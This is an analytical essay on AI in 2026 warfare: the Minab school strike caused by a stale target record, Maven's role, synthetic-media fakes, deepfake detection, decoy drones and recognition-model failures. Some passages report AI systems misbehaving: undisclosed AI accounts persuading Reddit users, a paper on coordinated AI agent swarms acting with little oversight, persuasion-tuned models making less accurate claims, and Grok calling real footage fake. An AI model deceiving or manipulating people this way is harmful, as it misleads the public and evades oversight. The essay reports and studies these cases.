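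The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from 2018 already showed the pitch and the walls. Either the officials' images were older than that or, as Albergotti's sources suggest, someone looked at them and missed the changes.

CNN reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for records that needed rechecking, but commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly (as cited in Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. According to Straight Arrow News, two sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

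Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one, officials told Bloomberg. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reported that Central Command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, which the officials blamed on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the centre's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and that staff already knew the lists were out of date.

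After the talks with Iran collapsed, staff had days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Minab site went into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing and assessing such lists had once taken hours, but people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part in the review that follows. At each stage, people remained highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility, according to The Free Press Journal.

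The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning, according to the Associated Press. Staff at the school began calling parents to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. He left for the supermarket with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

### The death toll and the inquiry

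| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, April 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | More than 150 | – |
| Iranian authorities | 175 | 168 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

DeCamp (2026) reports the prosecutor's figures in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, and Hindustan Times reports the UN mission's figures in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Associated Press reports the Airwars count. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives the count from Iranian authorities, and Aydogan gives the count from state media.

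Airwars has the best-supported count because it identified 157 of the dead by name. The two highest tolls probably contain a mistake. According to the Associated Press, state media soon gave the total as 168, and someone may later have mistaken this for the number of children. Some accounts also say the school was for girls, but the prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor, although officials had told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not be published until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. After the Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon accepted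 responsibility in less than a month.

ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) claimed in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility. It relayed a New York Times article about preliminary findings, and later reports contradict the claim. Cooper has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

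The public therefore knows about the inquiry only through anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. These sources may have had reasons to shift blame to the software, the commanders or Hegseth's cuts.

### What caused the error

According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why they expected this. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

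Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as its contract specifies while its users believe it does more. Two people who know the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but that users often form their own understanding of what such tools do.

CNN's account fits less well with overreliance on AI. If commanders saw alerts about old records and went ahead anyway, they were overriding a machine's warning. The two accounts may describe different people. A commander could have dismissed the alerts while a planner later in the process assumed that Maven would have caught any problem. The inquiry examined computer logs, which might settle the question if the Pentagon released them.

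Albergotti's sources, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed humans. In their view, analysts failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school, and AI would probably not have made this mistake. The wrong label seems to be older than Maven, since the site had changed by 2017. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. But Albergotti's article is weaker evidence of what people did that week, because it appeared less than three weeks after the strike and much of it describes how the military normally reviews targets.

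Law professor Rebecca Crootof also blames the institution, arguing in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the Pentagon used a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and had scrapped the practices meant to prevent such mistakes. But she thinks AI makes bad data more dangerous, because it spreads the consequences faster and makes people overconfident. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current military tasks can speed up that type of error.

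Other former officials emphasise the pace. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office until 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially in an operation of choice. The United States chose both the day and the number of targets, and no Iranian missile was heading for Central Command when its staff approved the Minab site. The Patriot crew in 2003, by contrast, believed they had about a minute to save themselves.

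The error would not have happened without the old record, because a correct label would have kept the school off the target list at any pace and with any software. It probably could have happened without Maven, since the IRGC's navy was a priority and a shorter list drawn up by hand might have included the same building. The old record doesn't explain why nobody checked it again. The best evidence on that comes from CNN's sources, who said the reason was haste.

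Commanders chose the pace, but software made it possible. If Sankar is right that planning 1,000 targets took six months in 2003, a president who wanted that many within days would have been told then that it was impossible. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. According to a report O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

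### Where more time would have helped

| Step | What could have exposed the error | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the database, 2016–2026 | The fence, the pitch, the analyst's note | Not in the last week; this needed linked systems and staff years earlier |
| Alerts about old records | A current satellite image | Probably, since commanders skipped the new check to save time |
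| Compiling the list in Maven | An automatic search for old or conflicting records | No |
| Last human check, 24 to 48 hours before a strike | A comparison of old and new images, or an internet search | Only if reviewers looked for new evidence |
| Lawyers and commanders | A question about the age of the evidence | Only if they sent the file back |
| Civilian harm review | A map of civilian sites in the area | Perhaps, if commanders had asked for it |

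Extra minutes would have done little for a reviewer who spent them on the same file. The site was labeled IRGC, everyone before had agreed, and it did adjoin a base. Albergotti points out that at the last check, reviewers had little reason to doubt the target without comparing current images with older ones. In this respect they resembled the participants who could check a robot's advice only against a fading memory.

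Rechecking the targets would have taken less time than the scale of the operation suggests. If comparing a new satellite image with the old one and searching public maps for the address takes half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Working twelve-hour shifts, Central Command's former team of ten could have finished in just over four days, while the one remaining person would have needed six weeks. If only 300 of the targets had alerts for old records, 20 people could have checked those in less than a day.

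The half hour and the 300 are assumptions. People who can read satellite images well are scarce, and Shanahan said that as early as 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill targeting jobs. It is also unclear from Bloomberg's report whether a civilian harm review would have raised doubts about the school. But the school's walls, pitch and play markings were visible from space, so this error was easier to find than most. It would take far longer to establish that an ordinary house hid a command post, or that a family lived above one.

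### More AI checks after the strike

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

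Software is well suited to this kind of check, although it may seem strange to respond to overreliance on AI with more AI. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets have the wrong label. If the software finds eight of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correctly labelled ones, reviewers receive about 58 alerts. Checking these at half an hour each takes 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list.

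Of the 942 targets without an alert, two would still be wrong. Before the strike, some staff believed that Maven checked for outdated information when apparently it didn't. Now that it does, staff have better reason to skip their own check, which makes those two wrong targets harder to catch. Neither Palantir nor Central Command has published how many errors the new checks miss.

Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, according to The Yeshiva World. An analyst who learns that a base has become a school must get the official record changed, or the old label may return in the next plan. The new checks produce alerts, and CNN's sources say there were also alerts in February. It is unclear from public descriptions of the changes whether an unresolved alert now blocks a strike or a commander in a hurry can still set it aside.

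## False information aimed at commanders and governments

The Minab school was on a target list because nobody had corrected an outdated record. An enemy can also supply false information on purpose, and AI has made this much easier. Synthetic media (images, audio, video or text made or altered by AI) can show an aircraft carrier on fire or a general admitting losses when neither has happened. The digital media researcher Timothy Graham told Copeland, a journalist on the BBC's verification team, that AI tools now do in minutes what used to require professional video production.

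A commander who believes a fake may act on something that never happened, and even a commander who doubts it has to wait while staff check. Staff who have seen many fakes may also start to reject true reports. Most published figures count how many people viewed a fake, which is little evidence of whether it caused false beliefs, delays or distrust inside a headquarters.

### The cost of checking

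If someone can make a fake in one minute and an analyst needs 30 minutes to check it, one forger can keep 30 analysts busy. No headquarters checks every post, so most fakes take up no analyst time, but a few plausible ones can cause long delays.

Fake reports can delay true ones even if an analyst recognises every fake. An analyst who needs an average of 30 minutes per report and receives seven reports every five hours is busy 70 per cent of the time. The queueing formula for a single reviewer gives an average wait of 70 minutes per report. If an enemy adds two plausible fakes every five hours, the analyst is busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to four and a half hours.

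Whoever a fake is about can check it most easily. The US Navy knows whether one of its carriers is burning, but a journalist or an allied government may have to look for independent evidence. Such evidence became harder to find in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, lengthened the delay on its images of the region around Iran from four days to two weeks. The longer delay mattered less to governments with their own satellites.

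Satellite images can be fake too. Iran's state-affiliated Tehran Times shared one that seemed to show damage to a US radar site in Qatar. According to TechBriefly (2026), someone had made it from a real image of a US naval base in Bahrain, and Google's watermark detector showed that a Google AI product had created or altered it. Watermark checks are quick, but they only work if the forger used a tool that leaves a watermark.

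### How a fake could reach a commander

If someone posts an AI-generated video of an allied port in flames on X, volunteers can write a Community Note saying it is fake, but the note becomes visible only if raters with different viewpoints agree that it is helpful. Only a small fraction of notes become visible, according to Brookings, an American think tank, and the share that raters find helpful has declined.

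Open-source analysts, who work from public material, may then look for earlier copies of the footage and compare the buildings with maps. A newsroom may use their findings or call the port. If the newsroom runs the story, an allied embassy may repeat it in a cable, and an intelligence officer may put the cable in the commander's morning summary. The officer should first compare the story with radar, satellite images and reports from nearby units.

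Any of these checks can fail. The Decoder reports that three leading German publications, Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung, ran AI-generated images they had received through an Iranian agency network. Whoever writes the summary may also leave out the word "unconfirmed".

Copying can also make a false claim look independently confirmed. A commander may see a news story, a cable and an open-source report that all repeat one post. If each source is right 80 per cent of the time and the claim was as likely true as false beforehand, agreement among three independent sources would make the claim more than 98 per cent likely to be true. If two of the sources only copied the third, the claim would still be 80 per cent likely to be true.

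Politicians who use social media themselves can skip most of these checks. TechBriefly reports that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, reposted a clip from the video game War Thunder as real combat with the words "Bye bye", then deleted it after a Community Note identified the game.

### Five cases from 2022 to 2026

| Fake | Reach | Correction | Known effect on official decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
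| President Zelensky "surrenders", March 2022 | A hacked Ukrainian news site, then social media; no reliable total | Same day | None |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, May 2023 | Verified accounts on Twitter and some foreign broadcasters; no reliable total | Within about half an hour of the fall in share prices | None |
| Pakistani general "admits" losing two jets, May 2025 | About 700,000 views for one post | About a day | None |
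| Strikes and downed jets in the Israel–Iran war, June 2025 | More than 100 million views for the top three videos | Within about a week | None |
| US carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire, March 2026 | 8 million views for one post | Official denial on 1 March | None, though the president telephoned a general |

In the fake 2022 video, Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, and the head didn't match the body. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release something like it, and Zelensky quickly answered with a video of his own. There is no sign that any unit surrendered. Soldiers would also have expected such an order to come from their own officers, so even a better fake would have had little chance of working.

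The measurable effect of the Pentagon image was on traders. CNN reported at the time that the Dow Jones share index fell by about 80 points between 10.06 and 10.10 a.m. and had recovered by 10.13. The local fire department denied the explosion at 10.27. Traders had therefore corrected their mistake before any official denial, probably because a real explosion at the Pentagon would have produced many other reports within minutes. An air-defence crew with one minute to decide would not have had time to notice that those reports were missing.

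During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, someone altered footage of an old press conference so that Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. Several Indian news outlets reported the supposed admission before Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, exposed the fake. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told parliament that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the king of the skies. He was relying on a fabricated front page, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed. Dar believed the fake, but he used it only to praise the air force.

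The next month, Israel attacked Iran, and BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* found three fake videos with more than 100 million views between them. Not every creator meant to deceive. AAP FactCheck's *US strikes on Iran spark fresh wave of disinformation* traced one video of a supposed American strike to a post that had clearly labelled it as AI-generated, but other users had reshared it without the label.

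#### The carrier that was not on fire

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the semi-official Iranian outlet Mehr reported that four ballistic missiles had hit the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln. US Central Command replied on 1 March that the missiles had not come close, according to Euronews (2026). PolitiFact found that a post claiming the ship had sunk had 8 million views by midday on 2 March.

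One video of the burning ship apparently came from the game Arma 3. *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (Duke, 2026) traced it to June 2025, when it accompanied a similar false claim. *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (Lead Stories, 2026) covered an AI-generated video of a carrier fire that had been online since at least March and was circulating again as news in September.

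According to News' *Trump claims videos of burning USS ship, Middle East buildings are AI-generated* (2026), President Trump said in mid-March that he had called a general to ask why the Abraham Lincoln looked as if it was burning down, and the general told him that it wasn't. If his account is accurate, a false claim reached the commander-in-chief and one phone call corrected it. Trump is the only public source for the call. He also quoted the general as saying that nobody had fired a bullet at the ship, whereas Central Command had said that missiles missed it.

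At about the same time, Trump made the opposite mistake, saying that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist and that Iran had faked them with AI. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026) notes that Reuters had verified images of an attack on two fuel tankers off the Iraqi port of Basra. Hafezi and Erickson's *Oil tankers burn as Iranian strikes defy Trump's claim* reports that Iraqi authorities blamed explosive-laden Iranian boats and that at least one crew member died. Trump was attacking the press when he made the claim, so it may not reflect his beliefs or his briefings. If he did believe it, he was underestimating a weapon that threatened shipping.

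In late August Trump posted an AI-generated video of a US attack on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export hub. No such attack had taken place, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026), an entry in an incident database whose summary is AI-generated. Iran dismissed the post. The United States had mostly avoided Iran's big oil facilities, and Iran had threatened devastating attacks on its Gulf neighbours if that changed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Iran could check with its own people on the island, but a Gulf government bracing for retaliation would have found it harder to verify whether the attack had happened.

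### True reports that people reject

After the strike on the Minab school, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but it was later verified as authentic, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026). Grok, the chatbot built into X, misidentified real footage of the ruined school as coming from Pakistan or Afghanistan, according to *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). EDMO also found people presenting real footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI-generated to support a rumour that he was dead. Grok also flagged videos of him as deepfakes, Brookings reports.

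The more fakes people have seen, the easier it is to dismiss inconvenient evidence as fake, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. This matters to a military staff because reports from the ground are one way to learn that a strike hit the wrong place. A staff that assumes pictures of dead children are propaganda may leave the error in its database and repeat it.

Distrust can also put civilians in danger. According to Rigot, many Iranians distrusted Israeli warnings of coming strikes in June 2025, while fake emergency alerts circulated alongside official messages. AI was only one reason for this distrust. The real warnings were vague or inaccurate, or arrived at night during an internet blackout, and people had learned to doubt what they heard after decades of official lies. There is no estimate of how many people stayed in danger because they thought a warning was fake.

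### How well people and software recognise fakes

On average, people do little better than guessing when they try to spot deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers covering about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent. The margin of error included 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

A little training helps people spot AI-generated faces. In 2025 Katie Gray and colleagues at the University of Reading tested 664 people. Untrained people with ordinary abilities recognised 31 per cent of the fakes, and untrained "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces, recognised 41 per cent. After five minutes of training on typical flaws, such as odd hairlines or too many teeth, similar groups recognised 51 and 64 per cent.

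Clues that a video is AI-generated don't last. In March 2026, PolitiFact advised readers to look for clips of eight seconds or less, because some video generators could produce nothing longer, and for the Google Gemini logo in the corner. A forger can crop out the logo or join several clips together, and later generators may produce longer clips.

Detection software also struggles with new material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Freely available models scored 50 per cent lower on video, 48 per cent lower on audio and 45 per cent lower on images than they had on older test sets, using a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from real media. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as forensic analysts. Skilled analysts therefore remain the best check on difficult cases, but they are scarce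 and work slowly.

If fakes are rare, most alerts will be false, as with the missile launchers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images in an intelligence feed are fake, and a detector flags 9 of them along with 99 real images. A staff that discards every flagged image loses eleven real images for every fake it removes. A detector that flags too many real images can thus lead staff to dismiss real evidence as fake, as the liar's dividend does, even when no one has lied about it.

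AI detectors also can't catch real footage that is presented as something else. Users passed off a clip of a 2015 warehouse fire in the Chinese city of Tianjin as an explosion in Tel Aviv. Even a perfect AI detector would not flag the clip, because the footage was real. To expose it, an analyst has to establish where and when it was filmed.

### Accounts that AI runs

A fake is more convincing when many people seem to confirm it. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said one operator in Pakistan had controlled 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos, according to NewsGhana's *AI Fake War Videos Flood Social Media as Iran Conflict Escalates*. All 31 were given names like "Iran War Monitor" on 27 February, the day before the war began. An analyst who counted accounts would have mistaken this one operator for 31 separate sources.

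It is unclear how much of this false information governments direct. Cyabra (2026), a company that sells analysis of fake accounts, attributed a significant portion of the content circulating in the first week of the war to Iran. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tracked 50 false claims over the first 25 days and found that only a small portion originated in Iranian state media. Both findings could be true if Iran worked through accounts with no visible link to it, or if most of the claims came from people who wanted views, since X pays users according to the audience their posts attract.

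Some operations imitate official sources. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned network, circulated a warning, supposedly from Israeli intelligence, for Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay indoors, according to WTOP News' *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026).

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that could come next. These agents would keep stable identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to replies, with little human oversight. The paper is a warning about what the technology makes possible, and it does not measure such groups in use.

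Experiments show that AI can change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Participants knew they were in a study and, unlike a military staff with its own sensors, usually had no way to observe the facts for themselves. Opinions on policy are also easier to change than beliefs about where an enemy brigade is.

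Another team, from the University of Zurich, secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments between November 2024 and March 2025, and the team claimed in a draft paper that the accounts changed minds three to six times as often as human users did. After the forum's moderators objected to the lack of consent, the researchers did not publish the study, so it never went through peer review. If the draft is right, AI accounts can take part in an online community for months without members noticing that they are AI.

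Some companies may be preparing to aim such tools at decision-makers. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that included profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a network of fake accounts, and there is no public evidence that it used the profiles to influence anyone.

### How often fakes mislead commanders

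Sceptics point out that most wartime fakes don't involve AI. PolitiFact observed in 2025 that real material in a false context had historically been more common than AI imagery during breaking news. Such material remains common. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran' includes fake and old* (October 2026) examined a video that mixed clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fabricated content.

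How large the AI share is depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| Notes on X in the weeks around the start of the 2026 war | 7–8% |
| Articles by 34 European fact-checking organisations, March 2026 | 20% |
| War claims checked by one Indian team, first 26 days | Nearly 50% |

The figure for X comes from Brookings, which counted notes containing terms such as "AI", "deepfake" or "bot". Some of those notes were probably wrong, and others may have concerned automated accounts. The share was only 1.5 per cent around the 2024 US election, so it has risen steeply, even if its current level is uncertain. The European figure comes from EDMO and covers every topic, from Covid-19 to elections. Of the 1,690 articles, 665 were about the Iran war and 338 about AI content. Even if all 338 had been about the war, they would have made up 51 per cent of the war articles.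 The Indian figure, from The Quint, is therefore at the top of the range that the European data allow. The Quint's fact-checkers also saw fewer old clips than in earlier wars.

The sceptics' claim that old footage dominates was better supported in 2023 than it is now. AI content has grown since then, though not steadily. In EDMO (2026), a report from July, it accounted for 210 of 1,361 articles (15 per cent), after a drop in May.

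They also argue that these fakes are made for the public. That is true of nearly all the cases above, but some fakes have targeted officials directly. In September 2024 someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister, held a live video call with Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba, and asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call. In June 2025 an impostor used an AI-generated imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts had failed.

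The sceptics' argument is strongest when applied to commanders. There is no publicly documented case in which synthetic media changed a military order, and no headquarters has published how many hours it spends checking fakes. The delay caused by checking has therefore only been estimated so far, and the evidence of distrust comes mainly from the public and politicians. Secrecy could hide some successful deceptions, since a deceived army has good reason to keep quiet. But the recent wars involved thousands of fakes and many talkative officials, so a serious case would probably have come out.

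Commanders can be deceived without AI. In 1944 the Allies used double agents, dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade the German command that the main invasion would come at Calais, and Germany held forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. The false reports reached German officers through their own spies and radio intercepts, and confirmed what many of them already expected. A video on social media lacks both advantages unless a source that the staff trust picks it up first.

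## Deceiving the systems that sort the data

In 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to look through a single day's images from the satellites of the American company Maxar, according to an estimate by its chief technology officer cited in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In Ukraine, AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Armed forces with this much data need software to look through it first, so an enemy can mislead a commander by misleading the software. If the software labels a wooden model as a missile launcher, the commander receives the mistake as a finding from a trusted system. The software may also overlook a real launcher, and then there is no alert for anyone to check.

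The US military also relies on fewer filters than it used to. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Analysts no longer have to move data between those systems, but they also have fewer chances to notice conflicting results. Some of Maven's output may reach commanders without any person handling it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the agency that analyses satellite images for the US government, said in March 2026 that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

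### Decoys, camouflage and jamming

The oldest method of deception changes what the sensor detects without altering the software. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American HIMARS rocket launchers. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Russian drones had spotted the copies and that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles within weeks. The drones' cameras had worked properly. A reviewer comparing images from several days might have noticed that a launcher never moved, left no tracks and had no supply trucks, but a single image would not have shown this.

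Camouflage makes targeting software miss targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. But software can also detect camouflaged targets that people miss. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that during an early American raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

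Jamming a radar or a drone's video link leaves a gap in the data. On a map that shows only detections, an area the sensors couldn't see looks the same as an empty one. A reviewer can tell them apart only if the map also shows when a sensor last had a clear view of each place.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Decoys can also overwhelm a defence that would recognise most of them given enough time. Russian air strikes now usually begin with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys, sent to saturate Ukraine's defences, according to a Royal United Services Institute study described in Breaking Defense (2026). Most of the attack drones are Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. The Gerbera, a foam and plywood decoy, resembles the Geran-2 and flies with it (*Russian Drone Warfare*, 2025). A second decoy, the wooden Parody, joined the attacks in early 2025, according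 to Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025).

Around half of the drones Russia launched in July 2025 were decoys, according to Re: Russia (2025). The share has been lower since then. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 38 per cent were decoys, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 3,065 strike drones in the same total, which makes the decoy share 40 per cent. In April 2026 Russia launched a record 6,583 drones, of which 35 per cent were decoys, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

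A Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. An interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. The table covers an attack by 100 drones and uses the middle of Frontliner's price ranges. It assumes $400,000 for each missile and $2,500 for each small interceptor drone of the kind Ukraine now builds.

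| | 65 Shaheds | 35 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | $3.9 million | $87,500 |
| Cost of one missile for each | $26 million | $14 million |
| Cost of one interceptor drone for each | $162,500 | $87,500 |

The decoys make up about 2 per cent of the attacker's costs but give the defender 54 per cent more objects to deal with. CSIS gives a lower price for the Shahed, $20,000 to $50,000, but at $35,000 the decoys would still make up less than 4 per cent of the attacker's costs.

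Decoys also take up the time of the people who sort radar tracks. If the Shaheds alone keep one crew busy 60 per cent of the time, adding the decoys raises that to 92 per cent. By the queueing formula for a single reviewer, the average wait for a track to be checked then rises from 1.5 to 12 times the length of one check. In practice the drones come in waves, so the wait is longer at the peak.

Defenders sort the drones in stages. Radar gives a drone's speed, height and route, and a network of microphones across Ukraine picks up the sound of its engine. The pilot of an interceptor drone may then see it on camera, but only after the defender has committed the interceptor. Even a drone correctly identified as a Gerbera decoy can still be a threat, because Ukrainian intelligence has found Gerberas that carried cameras or small warheads.

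Cheap interceptors reduce the need to identify drones before firing. If 65 per cent of unidentified drones are Shaheds and a shot succeeds 80 per cent of the time, firing a $400,000 missile is worthwhile only if a Shahed would otherwise do more than about $770,000 of damage (400,000 ÷ (0.65 × 0.8)). For a $2,500 interceptor drone the threshold is about $4,800, so the defender can fire at nearly every unidentified drone. Counting lives as well as damage would make firing worthwhile more often. The defender can still run out of interceptors or pilots, and slower interceptors may not catch the newer jet-powered Shaheds. Ukraine therefore flies several types, from cheap ones for the last kilometre to faster ones farther forward, according to Air Force Times.

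Decoys also make it harder to judge how well a defence is working. Ukraine intercepted 81 per cent of the drones in December 2025, and 987 got through, but the overall rate doesn't show how many of those were decoys. Ukraine stopped every attack drone if all 987 were decoys, but only 68 per cent of the 3,065 that Anokhin counted if none were.

Russia plans to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, according to Frontliner. If it launches them in that ratio, the share of decoys will rise again to 45 per cent.

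### When the recognition model meets something new

Even without an enemy's interference, a recognition model can fail when objects look different from those in its training images. The published figures for Maven vary widely:

| Setting | Published result |
|---|---|
| First week of combat trials, from December 2017 | About 80% accuracy |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
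| Afghanistan | 70% success |
| Philippines | 30% success |
| Overall, published in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Under 30% |

The first figure comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* and the second from Kraus. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because most alerts can be false when the base rate is low. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, gives the results for Afghanistan, where people walked in front of dusty yellow ground, and for the Philippines, where the background was green jungle. Air Force Times relays the 2024 figures from Bloomberg.

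The 2024 figures are now old, and retraining can improve a model quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in February 2022, but that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. According to Kraus, one US Army corps passed Ukraine 267 possible targets on a record day, which it had found with Maven's help. This is evidence that the models had become useful, but it doesn't show how often they were right.

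Maven as a whole has no newer public score. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA, the satellite-image agency, describes its recognition as having "high accuracy" but gives no number. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. Manson says automatic target recognition has not been successful with the smaller models that run on the drone itself. Matviyuk's March 2026 estimate of less than half also concerns software in weapons, not in a headquarters.

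In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the agency, explains why models go out of date. Enemies modify their equipment and hide it in new ways, while secrecy rules keep developers from the images they need for retraining and approval procedures prevent changes to the models. Despite these problems, she considers the military's continued reliance on manual analysis a strategic vulnerability and wants developers to retrain models continuously.

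An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the researcher Paul Scharre, describes an American test in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, although a human guard would have noticed them.

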